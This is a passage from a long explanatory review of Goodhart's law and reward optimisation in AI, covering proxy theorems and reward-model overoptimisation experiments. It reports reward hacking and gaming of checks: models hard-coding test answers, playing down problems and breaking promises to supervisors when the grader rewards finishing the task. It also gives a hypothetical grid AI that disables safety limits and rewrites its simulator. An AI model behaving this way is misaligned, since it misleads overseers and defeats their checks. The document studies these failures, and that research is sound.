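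*Regressional* Goodhart happens because selecting for a proxy also selects for its errors. Height helps in basketball, but a random seven-footer probably isn't as good as the best player, who may be much shorter. The optimiser's curse and the results on independent errors also fall under this mechanism. *Goodhart Taxonomy* treats it as the mildest, since the option with the highest score is still the best choice. That is true in the normal example, but not in the alley and buggy plan examples.

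*Extremal* Goodhart happens when the proxy takes such extreme values that its usual relationship with the goal no longer holds. Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, needed leg braces to walk. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is another example, since revenue and true utility rise together until all four features reach 5, then diverge. Another reader of *When is Goodhart catastrophic* points out that smiling faces are a good sign of happy people until the world contains many more imitation faces than people. Correcting for known random errors wouldn't help in these cases. *Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the extremal mechanism as harder to anticipate than the regressional one, because behaviour can change sharply as a system becomes more powerful.

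*Causal* Goodhart happens when someone's intervention changes the relationship between the proxy and the goal. A person who sees that basketball players are tall might take up basketball to grow taller. Manheim and Garrabrant also describe someone who uses wind measurements to decide where to put windmills. Building too many in one place slows the wind there.

A recommender system can change its users in a similar way. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a user whose stated preferences drift towards whatever the system has already shown them. The proxy was a prediction of the user's satisfaction that underestimated this drift. Across 100,000 settings of the recommender, the proxy and real satisfaction had a correlation of 0.8. The best setting gave a real satisfaction of 56,539, but the one with the highest proxy score gave only 986. The simulation is very simple, and they don't regard it as strong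 evidence about real recommenders. But it shows why testing a recommender on old data can mislead, since the users in that data don't change in response to the recommender being tested.

*Adversarial* Goodhart involves another agent with its own goals. For example, would-be professional players might lie about their height. In a story about colonial India, the British paid a reward for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. None of the theorems above includes an agent like this. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) said the effect was unlikely in its experiments because the models were too weak to manipulate their reward on purpose, and warned that its results might not hold for stronger models. A capable AI system might learn what its graders look for and write a persuasive case for a bad plan. Evidence that the graders' ordinary mistakes are light-tailed would do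 little to rule this out.

### When a proxy is harmless

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that a system can safely maximise an incomplete proxy if it holds every omitted feature at its current level and the proxy values the other features correctly given those levels. In Neth's example, if beauty has to stay at 3, the system raises happiness to 3.58 and stops, with a true utility of 6.58. This is within 0.06 of the best possible result, even though the proxy omits beauty. The method is hard to apply to features that nobody has thought to list.

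A minimum level can also help. If beauty can't fall below 2, the system ends with happiness at 4 and a true utility of 6. That is as good as starting with both features at 3, and much better than starting with both at 2.

Maximising a proxy can produce the best outcome when the omitted feature is a poor use of resources. Neth gives an example in which true utility is x + 2y, the limit is x + y ≤ 5 and the proxy is y. At the limit, each extra unit of y requires giving up one unit of x but is worth twice as much. If neither feature can fall below 0, the system cuts x to 0, raises y to 5 and reaches a true utility of 10, the best possible. This works only because trading x for y remains worthwhile until x reaches 0. More often, each extra unit of a feature is worth less than the one before or requires giving up more of something else, as with revenue on the website.

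When a proxy's errors are random, there are reassuring results for two cases. In the first, the errors are independent of the goal and have light enough tails. In the second, the goal and the errors are jointly normal, and a proxy that correlates positively with the goal remains useful however hard the system optimises it. Designers can check a correlation with ordinary data, but the tails are much harder to check because the errors that matter most are too rare to show up in a sample of ordinary size.

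A designer who can't establish any of this could put more information into the objective, or stop the system early, while the proxy and true utility are still rising together. In the website example, stopping early would mean stopping when all four features reached 5, but the designers chose their proxy because they couldn't measure two of those features.

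## How exact must the criteria be before full maximisation is safe?

A designer who can't write down the true utility might still find a proxy that is nearly right about every option, and a system can safely maximise such a proxy. Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1 and the proxy is never off by more than 0.05. At worst, it overrates the option the system picks by 0.05 and underrates the best option by 0.05, so the system's pick is at most 0.1 worse than the best option. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a similar bound for reward functions.

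Designers can rarely check every option, so they test the proxy on a sample. As *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) explains, a good result shows only that the proxy is accurate on cases like those in the sample, and a system that optimises the proxy will move on to other cases. The paper constructs a measure of the distance between two reward functions that bounds the worst-case loss, but to use it on a proxy, a designer needs the true reward for comparison.

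### One wrong state

How bad can a proxy be if it passes a strict test? Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026), in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, give the example of an AI system that controls two switches at a railway junction:

| What the trains do | True utility | Proxy |
|---|---|---|
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
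| Both turn and crash | 0 | 1 |

The proxy is right about three states out of four, but a system that maximises it will crash the trains. With twenty switches there would be over a million states, and a proxy could be right about all but one of them and still cause the crash. Cross and colleagues prove that if people regard no state as perfect, any test that tolerates even one wrong state can pass a proxy that leads to the worst state. A test can tolerate more errors if people regard some states as perfect, because a proxy that is certain to lead to the worst state must then be wrong about every perfect state too.

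If the world varies continuously, the error can be even harder to find. A proxy can match the true utility function except for a spike that reaches the maximum at the worst state. A full maximiser would choose that state. But if the spike is thin enough, a random sample of states will almost never land on it, so the proxy passes any test that tolerates a small share of large errors.

A proxy that includes everything people value can still give those things the wrong relative weights. A restaurant's AI system might count both the number of meals and customers' satisfaction, but give satisfaction too little weight and spend its whole budget on as many cheap meals as possible. The loss is limited because the system always ends in a state where no feature can rise unless another falls. In the example of the website whose four features had squares adding up to at most 100, the worst such state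 has one feature at 10 and the others at 0, for a true utility of 10. That is half the best possible result, and worse than the 14.1 from the proxy that left out two features but weighted the other two correctly.

These results are worst cases. Cross and colleagues show that catastrophic proxies exist, but they don't show that training is likely to produce one, and they describe their spiked function as not particularly natural.

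### Which errors are likely?

Training may often ignore a thin spike. Under policy gradient, the usual training method, an output that the model almost never produces has almost no influence. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove this for a simplified model in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*. But the protection weakens quickly as training continues. In one setting of their formula, an output that the proxy overrates by one point is guaranteed to shift at most 1% of the final policy's probability if the model's initial chance of producing it is below about one in 1.1 million. If training lasts twice as long, that chance must be below one in 24 billion for the guarantee to hold. A full maximiser has no such protection, since it considers every option, however unlikely.

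Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, lists weak points in the usual case for catastrophe. *Cruxes in Katja Grace's Counterarguments* explains one of them, that small differences between utility functions may do little harm. AI systems have learned what human faces look like without leaving out the nose, so perhaps they can learn human values as well. This is a fair point about typical faces, but a maximiser looks for the highest-scoring case. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune showed in 2015 that image classifiers can be highly confident about images that people can't recognise.

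People's values can diverge in the same way. AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from variance in human values* compares classical utilitarians, who want as much happiness and as little suffering as possible, with negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering. The two groups would agree about most everyday choices, but if they could remake the world completely, classical utilitarians would fill it with intense happiness, while negative utilitarians would leave it empty.

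An ordinary mistake in the criteria can also make full maximisation unsafe. People look ahead when they choose, so they favour useful steps as well as things they enjoy for their own sake. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) uses a three-state example to show what happens if a proxy confuses the two. In a concrete version, a holiday lasts a day and is worth 200, packing for it takes a day and is worth −1, and between holidays a person works for an average of 98 days, worth 0 each. The true average is 1.99 a day. The proxy values packing at 10 instead of −1 because it leads to a holiday. A system that maximises this proxy will have the person pack for ever, since that scores 10 a day and taking holidays scores only 2.1. The true average then falls to −1 a day, the lowest possible.

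The system maximises the daily average, so the proxy's error of 11 is large compared with an average of 2, even though it is small compared with a holiday worth 200. The same paper proves that a standard way of learning rewards from people's choices makes this kind of mistake if people judge each step by what it leads to. The disaster itself has so far been proved only for the three-state example, and it depends on the best state being hard to revisit and the merely promising one being easy to stay in.

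### A minimum number of bits

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain to be safe. They start with two baselines. The first is the value of an *uninformed policy*, chosen without any knowledge of the environment or what people want. An untrained humanoid robot with such a policy falls over and lies there, which is useless but harmless. The second is the value of competently maximising an *unrelated reward*. A superintelligent robot with a random goal would rearrange the world to suit that goal, probably with terrible results for people.

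By their definition, a catastrophe means doing worse on average than a threshold somewhere between these baselines. For example, an AI system might maintain the software of a power grid. If it knows nothing, the grid runs much as its human operators run it, because random code changes are unlikely to be accepted. But its proxy might reward few outages and good results in simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so a capable system could loosen the safety limits that trigger them and rewrite the simulator to keep passing the tests. That could lead to a huge blackout. However, if the threshold is close to the uninformed baseline, a grid that runs only slightly worse than today also counts as a catastrophe.

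Their first theorem states that, to stay above the threshold, the proxy must carry at least this many bits of information about the true reward:

(1 / p) × [t × log₂(t / b) + (1 − t) × log₂((1 − t) / (1 − b))]

Here t is the threshold and b is the value of maximising an unrelated reward, plus half its standard deviation. The *attainability* p is the chance that a capable agent could bring about one exact outcome if it tried, averaged over the environments it might face. The theorem uses the value of p for the most attainable outcome. The part in square brackets is a *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another.

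With t = 0.5 and b = 0.01, the divergence is 0.5 × log₂(50) + 0.5 × log₂(0.505), or 2.33 bits. If attainability is one in a million, the proxy needs at least 2.33 million bits.

A simplified version of the proof shows why the two parts multiply. There are a million menus, each listing a great many outcomes, of which one in 100 is good. Only one menu will be available, and the agent will pick the outcome on it that the proxy rates highest. With a random proxy, the top-rated outcome is good on one menu in 100. To make it good on half the menus, the designer must supply at least 2.33 bits of information per menu. The designer doesn't know which menu will be available, so the proxy needs this information for all million.

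But 2.33 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, less than a typical photo. It would be expensive to collect from people's choices, since a choice between two options conveys at most one bit. But language models learn from trillions of words, so a requirement of this size needn't stop anyone. (It is only a minimum, so a proxy that meets it may still be unsafe.)

Marklund and colleagues reach far larger figures for a coding agent like the one on the power grid. An outcome for this agent is a complete record of everything it will observe, including every request, data feed and log. They suggest specifying one record might take terabytes. Any particular record is very unlikely to be attainable, so the proxy might have to cover millions or billions of them. Specifying the proxy could then require millions or billions of terabytes, which nobody could supply.

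The number of records is plausible, but the terabytes are doubtful. Picking out a good record takes few bits if good ones are common, even if writing one out takes terabytes. If one in 100 is good, the paper's formula gives 6.6 bits. With a threshold of 0.5, the divergence would reach a terabyte only if b were a decimal point followed by nearly five trillion zeros. It could be that small if we count every possible string of characters as a record, because nearly all of them would be gibberish. But then one short rule, that the record has to make sense, would exclude most of the bad ones, and the theorem assumes that no such rule exists.

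### How far do values generalise?

The first theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent, so a designer who learns that one blackout is bad learns nothing about a blackout that lasts a minute longer. Because human values are more regular than this, Marklund and colleagues prove a second theorem, in which outcomes fall into known clusters. All outcomes in a cluster have the same reward, and rewards are independent across clusters. The formula stays the same, except that p is now the chance that the agent can reach at least one outcome in a given cluster.

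The authors concede that this can lower the bound, but argue that it may not lower it at all. They consider an environment without chance events, where the outcomes in a cluster are either all attainable or all unattainable. A cluster is then no easier to reach than a single outcome, so the proxy still needs 2.33 million bits.

The bound depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose instead that each outcome has a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, independently of the others, and that each cluster contains a million outcomes. The agent can then reach at least one outcome in a given cluster 63% of the time, and the bound falls from 2.33 million bits to 3.7 bits.

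For ordinary work, broad clusters of outcomes seem much easier to reach than single outcomes. If a system can't keep the lights on in one way, it can usually find another. The pessimistic assumption is more worrying for a system powerful enough to create situations unlike any that people have judged, because nobody knows in advance which of their judgments would still apply.

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, finds that shared background matters in a different model, where a person and an AI system exchange messages until they probably agree on the expected value of an objective. If they start with the same beliefs about the possible states of a task, the number of messages they need doesn't depend on how many states there are. If they start with different beliefs, Nayebi's guarantee requires a number of messages that grows in proportion to the number of states,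 and a task described by thirty yes-or-no facts has about a billion states.

The independence assumption also means that the designer can't recognise any kind of outcome as safe in advance. Even a simple case gives the pessimists some support. A power company might consider an outcome safe if nobody changes the grid's software, and an objective that rewards only this would take very few bits to specify. But a full maximiser might lock out the company's engineers to prevent any changes.

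### Asking people later

The theorem also requires the designer to fix the proxy before knowing what outcomes the environment will allow. If the designer could see the available outcomes first, seven bits would be enough, because they can specify any one of the first 128 outcomes, and there is a 72% chance that at least one of these is good. So Marklund and colleagues recommend updating the objective as the system works, for example by having it ask people about outcomes it is unsure of. This could greatly reduce the information needed, provided that people can recognise a bad outcome before the system causes it.

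Both theorems concern an agent that knows its environment and maximises fully. Marklund and colleagues write that their results apply to any objective that modern AI development produces. The results may apply to those objectives, but companies usually stop training early and then release a model that no longer changes. The researchers acknowledge that such a model isn't an explicit maximiser, and leave open whether it might act like one.

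### Goldilocks' Law

Partial maximisation of a poor proxy can be better than both full maximisation and doing nothing. Marklund and colleagues call this *Goldilocks' Law*. In their model, the system starts from the best uninformed policies and moves towards those with higher proxy scores. It chooses each policy with probability proportional to the policy's initial probability times e^(λ × proxy score), where λ is the optimisation pressure.

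Suppose the power grid's AI system chooses between plans. Half are good, with a true value of 1 and a proxy score of 1. The rest are useless and score 0 on both, except for one plan in a million that disables the safety cut-outs. That plan has a true value of −1 but a proxy score of 2.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.92 |
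| 15 | −0.73 |
| 20 | −1.00 |

At low pressure the system mostly learns to avoid useless plans, but at high pressure it finds the disastrous one, which is to disable the cut-outs. At a pressure of 10 it does this one time in 24, although the average still looks excellent.

The theorem is weaker than the table might suggest. It guarantees that, however few bits are available, *some* proxy optimised at *some* pressure beats the best uninformed policy, as long as equally promising uninformed policies can lead to different outcomes. The proof uses a proxy that combines a weak signal of the true reward with random noise, and shows that the first small increase in pressure helps. The improvement may be tiny, and the guarantee doesn't cover a proxy that favours bad outcomes from the start. The theorem also doesn't show how to find the best pressure.

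A designer who doesn't know the best pressure can still limit the damage if the proxy's errors are bounded. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows that the average gap between the proxy and the true reward can change by at most M × √(d/2), where M is the width of the range of possible errors and d is the KL divergence between the system's new behaviour and its original behaviour. The bound doesn't guarantee any improvement, and it can be very loose. In the power grid example, at a pressure of 5, the bound is 1.7, but the gap grows by less than 0.001.

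### A limit set in advance

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that general-purpose AI needs a limit on optimisation before anyone knows at what point optimisation becomes dangerous. They first observe that a trained model never fully satisfies its objective, because it can't represent every possible function, it learns from limited data, and training stops before it finds the best solution. The objective also differs from what the developers want. For both reasons, the model's behaviour always differs somewhat from what the developers intended.

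Maier and colleagues then turn to the theorems on heavy tails, in which whether a proxy fails depends on how often very large errors occur. Nobody can measure this for a general-purpose system, because that would require a formula for what people want. Since the errors can grow in many directions that the objective doesn't constrain, they think it plausible that strong optimisation will do harm by default. They add that a capable system with the wrong goal would have reasons to resist correction, which could make the harm irreversible. They therefore recommend stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity.

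The first part of this argument is sound, but it doesn't establish that the gap is dangerous. A proxy that is never off by more than 0.05 still differs from true utility, yet fully maximising it loses at most 0.1. One of the unavoidable errors weakens the case for the conclusion, because a model that stops short of the best solution optimises the proxy less strongly. The claim about a plausible default extends results for particular distributions to systems whose errors nobody has measured. Maier and colleagues acknowledge that the results cover only those distributions, but this evidence doesn't support their conclusion that a limit is *necessary*.

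*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (2022) recommends, for a different reason, that developers restrict the available policies or control the optimisation. Some change of policy will raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, unless both give the same ranking of all policies or one of them has the same value for every policy. But the result shows only that such a change exists, and the policy with the highest proxy score may still be a good one.

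A limit is easier to justify as a precaution. If a mistake could be irreversible and nobody can rule out a spike in the proxy, giving up some performance may be worth it. But a developer who can't locate the breaking point can't be sure that a chosen limit is below it. Raising the pressure gradually and watching the results would help only if problems appeared early enough. In the power grid example, the average falls only from 0.99 to 0.92 as the pressure rises from 5 to 10, but it drops to −0.73 by 15.

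## What has happened when AI systems were optimised against proxies?

In the power grid example, the best optimisation pressure was easy to find because we knew the true value of every plan. Nobody knows those values for a real AI system, but researchers can choose something measurable to stand in for true utility, optimise a model against a proxy for it, and see when the proxy and the stand-in diverge.

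### The rise and fall of the gold score

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI tested what happens when a language model is optimised against a proxy. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the "gold" reward. The gold model compared 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers used its choices to train smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, as proxies. They then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked whether its answers had improved according to the gold model.

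The researchers optimised against the proxy in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Reinforcement learning changes the language model itself. In both cases, they measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence between the new behaviour and the original. For best-of-n this is log n − (n − 1)/n, using natural logarithms, so picking the best of 10 answers gives 1.4 and the best of 1,000 gives 5.9.

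The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence and the gold score starts at 0, these formulas fitted the results:

Best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here α reflects how much early optimisation helps, and β reflects how much the proxy's errors lower the gold score. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

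With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the best-of-n formula gives these scores:

| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 1.16 |

The peak comes at about 1,400 answers, and the decline after it is very gentle. To lose the whole gain, the language model would have to write about 200 billion answers to each question. Best-of-n is a mild form of optimisation, because the pressure grows only with the logarithm of n. Reinforcement learning has no such brake, since its KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of training steps. If its formula still holds that far out, the gain is gone once the KL divergence reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. (It also takes more KL divergence to achieve the same improvement, so nobody can use this measure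 to compare the two methods.)

Larger proxies and more data both led to higher gold scores, but proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A language model with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it started out better. Its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was also almost the same. Within this small range of sizes, the more capable model therefore did not exploit the proxy more than the less capable one.

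The researchers also tried penalising the language model for drifting from its original behaviour. The penalty had the same effect as stopping training early, because training settled at a lower KL divergence but the gold score at any given divergence stayed the same. They warned that this result might depend on their training settings.

Gao and colleagues point out that independent, normally distributed errors in the proxies can't explain the gold score's fall, because they would only have slowed its rise. Either the errors had heavy tails, or they depended on what kind of answer the proxy was judging. Kwa and colleagues later found mostly light tails in two other reward models, which makes the second explanation more likely. The optimiser had probably found kinds of answer that the proxy regularly overrated.

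### What more data buys

The 2022 experiment showed that more comparisons help, but did not yield a clean formula for how much. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) give one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000. For each proxy, they tried best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers and recorded the highest gold score. This peak grew extremely slowly, roughly as the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons.

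Their theory explains why. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and they carry no information about any others. The best an optimiser can do is to pick the best of the answers it knows about, and the best of N draws from a bell curve improves very slowly as N grows. The theory gives this ceiling on the gain over the original model:

gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

K is the limit on KL divergence, σ is the standard deviation of the answers' true values, p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question, and M is the number of comparisons. If σ and p are both 1 and K is large, the ceiling on the gain is 3.8 standard deviations with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000. Doubling the ceiling for 600 comparisons would take about a trillion comparisons. The formula also suggests how hard to optimise, because the data can't support any further gain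 once K is well above log(pM).

The evidence for slow growth is strong, but it is weaker for the exact formula. For the smallest proxy, the square root of the logarithm accounted for 99.2% of the variation in the peaks, compared with 99.0% for the plain logarithm and 57% for a straight line. When the researchers added noise that reversed a third of the gold model's choices, the plain logarithm fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The square root of the logarithm fitted the larger proxies better.

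The same theory helps to separate the effect of maximising from the effect of a bad proxy. Aouad and colleagues construct an ideal proxy to show that their ceiling is nearly attainable. It scores each answer at its average true value given the comparisons, so any rise in the expected score is an equal rise in expected true value. Extra optimisation may eventually stop raising expected true value, but it can't lower it. The fall in the gold score therefore wasn't an inevitable result of maximising with limited data. The proxies must have overrated some answers by more than the evidence justified, and maximising selected those answers. Smith and Winkler's remedy for the optimiser's curse applies the same principle by pulling uncertain estimates towards the average.

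Both experiments measure how far one reward model's scores diverge from another's. The gold model may give higher scores to answers that flatter people, and a proxy trained on its labels would learn to do the same. In that case, optimising against the proxy could move answers away from what people want well before the gold score starts to fall.

### Score-chasing in larger models

Large language models have found many ways to score well without doing what their developers want. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) sorts them by what the model exploits. At the simplest level, a model exaggerates features that tend to go with good answers, such as length, politeness or agreement. It may also guess an answer and make up the reasoning for it. More sophisticated models exploit the biases of whatever judges them, or interfere with the tests.

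The survey traces these behaviours to a loss of information. A reward reduces everything people care about to one number, so a valid proof and a fabricated argument may get the same score, and training then favours whichever is easier to produce. Many developers now use *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR), which scores answers with automatic checks such as a program's tests. Wang and colleagues note that these checks usually cover only the final result, so RLVR is still vulnerable to reward hacking, contrary to a common assumption. They also hypothesise that hacking gets worse as models become more capable.

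*Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, trained language models in four environments, each with a deliberate loophole. One used a proxy metric, and another let the model evaluate itself. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes without being told to. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning finds flaws in an objective, but because the researchers planted the flaws, it is weak evidence of how common such flaws are in ordinary training.

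Models also do this in ordinary use. *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs*, an essay from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, reports that current systems routinely write the expected answers to test cases into their programs, train on test data and play down problems to score well. In June 2026 the evaluation organisation METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release and detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software.

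These reports leave it unclear whether the models are maximising anything. A model that skips difficult tests may have learned a trick that used to earn reward. Another may work out what its grader rewards and do that, whatever it is. If the grader began rewarding something else, the second model should change its behaviour to match, while the first should keep using its trick. Redwood Research describes the misbehaviour as "still somewhat incoherent", which fits a collection of tricks better than a single aim.

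### Changing what a model believes about its grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested those predictions at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research. It defines *reward-seeking* as the extent to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, because a reward-seeker can behave well if the grader rewards good behaviour.

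Telling a model in its instructions what the grader likes doesn't work well, since a capable model may suspect a test. The researchers instead changed its beliefs by further training:

1. They generated thousands of fictional news articles, style guides and memos in which, for example, OpenAI's grader rewards double quotation marks in programs and OpenAI's leadership wants single ones.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
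3. They gave both copies ordinary programming tasks and counted the quotation marks.

A model that follows the grader will use double marks in the first copy and single marks in the second, and a model that follows the leadership will do the opposite. The documents must describe conflicting preferences because, in early trials, they described only one party's preference and models tended to infer that everyone else wanted the same thing.

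The researchers applied this method to four checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model. The run was meant to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They set the grader against the leadership, users, and a fictional European law on three matters of coding style. Averaged over 14 kinds of programming task, the grader's influence grew from the earliest checkpoint to the latest against all three rivals. The balance among the rivals changed much less, so the later model hadn't just become more responsive to documents about authority in general. Of the four tasks the researchers studied most closely, the trend was clear on two and mixed on the other two.

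They then replaced quotation marks with honesty. The model has to promise a supervisor that it won't use a certain tool, but it can't finish its programming task without that tool. Some documents described a grader who rewards finishing the task and leaders who want honesty, and others reversed this. The table gives the share of trials in which the model broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
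|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late checkpoint's behaviour depended far more on what it believed about the grader. A second test, in which the model was under pressure to falsify reports to a regulator, produced the same pattern.

The late checkpoint broke its promise about as often before it had seen any documents, so the 87% should not be read as dishonesty that the documents caused. The belief that honesty would be rewarded did change its behaviour, and with that belief it was more honest than the early checkpoint. Further optimisation therefore seems to have made the model better behaved under a grader that always rewards honesty. The danger arises when the grader is wrong or the model thinks nobody is grading.

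### How close is this to maximising reward?

A model that cared only about its grader's approval would follow the grader on quotation marks every time, because doing so costs nothing. If it always remembered the documents, its two copies would differ by 100 percentage points. Højmark and colleagues measured similar gaps in two other models, using a choice between two ways of writing a list in the programming language Python. For each model, they compared the ordinary version with one that Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks until it learned to cheat on the tests:

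| Model | Gap before this training | Gap after it |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents never mentioned the cheats the models had learned, so the larger gaps suggest that training taught the models something more general about pleasing graders. The retrained gpt-oss-120b comes fairly close to full reward-seeking on this task. Kimi is still far from it, though documents about OpenAI may also have been less relevant to Kimi.

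Anthropic has found related evidence inside its models. Its report on Claude Fable 5, cited by Højmark and colleagues, found that the model internally distinguishes easily exploited training environments from others. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representation of the grader, the model's behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor found signs that the model was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even when neither the instructions nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one.

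None of this shows that reward-trained models become explicit maximisers. The o3 result comes from one training run, the tasks were mostly short, and OpenAI doesn't release models straight from a run without safety training. The method also needed a lot of adjustment. To check it, the researchers trained three models, each to please a known party, and the method identified the right party each time on simple programming tasks. But on the other three kinds of task, the model trained to please users still leaned slightly towards the grader.

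The effect may not be general either. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026), vigji did not find it in Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after RLVR. Olmo's training may not have produced reward-seeking, or the documents may not have had their intended effect. Højmark and colleagues warn that a null result on a new model may only reflect a poor set-up. We can't tell whether o3 or Olmo is more typical until someone repeats the test on more training runs.

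### Why varied training might favour seeking reward

Turner expected a robot rewarded for putting rubbish in bins to end up caring about rubbish and bins, not about reward. That argument is most convincing when the robot has only one job. If it also has to water plants, sort letters and answer the phone, every job gives it practice at working out what will earn reward, but it practises the habits specific to a job only when that job comes up.

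Suppose a specialised habit earns the reward in only one environment, while reward-seeking earns it in every environment but starts out 1,000 times less likely than the habit. Each round of training makes any successful strategy 1.1 times as likely, relative to the unsuccessful ones. After 100 rounds in one environment, both strategies have grown by the same factor, so reward-seeking is still 1,000 times less likely. If the 100 rounds are instead split evenly over ten environments, each with its own specialised habit, each habit grows for only ten rounds. Reward-seeking grows for all 100 and ends up about five times as likely as each habit.

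This is a simplified version of the idea behind *Physics of RL*, an essay that uses a toy mathematical model to examine when training selects for reasoning about reward. In that model, enough variety in training makes reward-seeking dominant even if it starts out much rarer. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, develops a more general framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the pressures that make a trait more or less common during training. The researchers have verified it on several models and training methods. Such measurements could help test the hypothesis in *Physics of RL* that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge.

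That hypothesis holds only if what the model learns about pleasing one grader carries over to the next, and if reward-seeking works about as well as the specialised habits. A sincere wish to do what users want would also carry over between environments, and where the graders are accurate it would earn about as much reward. Varied environments therefore favour general strategies, but they don't determine which one the model learns. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar point about a family of motives that would all score well in training. It says it is far from certain that any of them will arise, and it doesn't present reward-seeking as especially likely among them.

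If the hypothesis holds, it complicates a common remedy for proxies, which is to train on more kinds of task. This exposes narrow tricks, because a trick that works on one grader fails on another. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose checking a system on requirements it never encountered in training, which would also expose these tricks. But a model that is good at guessing what any grader rewards might pass that check as easily as one whose goal is to help.

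### Hacks that a better objective fixes

Many reward hacks have done no damage, and developers have removed them by correcting the objective. The key–value store that saved no values never held customer records, and less predictable test data would rule out its shortcut. The one-legged robots that stood still began to move once their designers combined the scores differently. In both cases, the designers could identify the fault in the objective and then continue optimising.

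Mathematics provides the best evidence that strong optimisation can be safe. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua note that when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem and a sound proof checker judges the result, the criterion and the desired outcome are the same. However hard a system searches for something the checker will accept, whatever it finds will be a valid proof. This depends on the theorem being the one people wanted to prove, and few tasks outside mathematics have such a reliable test.

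In other cases, correcting the objective becomes harder as models improve. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua expect more capable models to exploit subtler gaps between the objective and what developers want. Their example is a program that passes every test and runs very fast but has a bug on some input that nobody tried. Developers can't close such a gap until they notice it, and they have no reason to look for it when the score is high.

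A correction may also work differently on a reward-seeker. If a model has learned only to skip difficult tests, penalising this should stop it. A reward-seeker may instead learn that this particular grader penalises skipping. Højmark and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by some of the same researchers, in which training a model not to deceive people generalised much less well to new situations when the model was more aware of its graders. They call this preliminary support for the idea. If it holds up, a developer who corrects an objective will also need to check how the model behaves when it detects no sign of the corrected grader.

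## Do today's AI models behave as expected utility maximisers?

Developers train a language model on text and then on rewards, without writing a utility function into it, and the resulting model may have no stable aims. Its choices could still fit a utility function, as if it were maximising one. In 2025 and 2026 researchers tested this on dozens of models, mostly with a method that economists use on people. They offered a model two options, recorded its choice, and repeated this thousands of times.

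### Fitting utilities to choices

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) drew pairs from a list of 500 possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. For each pair, 23 language models had to choose one event by answering "A" or "B". The order of the options can sway a model, so the researchers asked each question in both orders and recorded how often the model chose each event.

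They then looked for the utilities that best explained these frequencies. They treated the utility of an event as a draw from a bell curve with average μ and standard deviation σ, which allows for some inconsistency. The chance of choosing A over B is then

P(A over B) = Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

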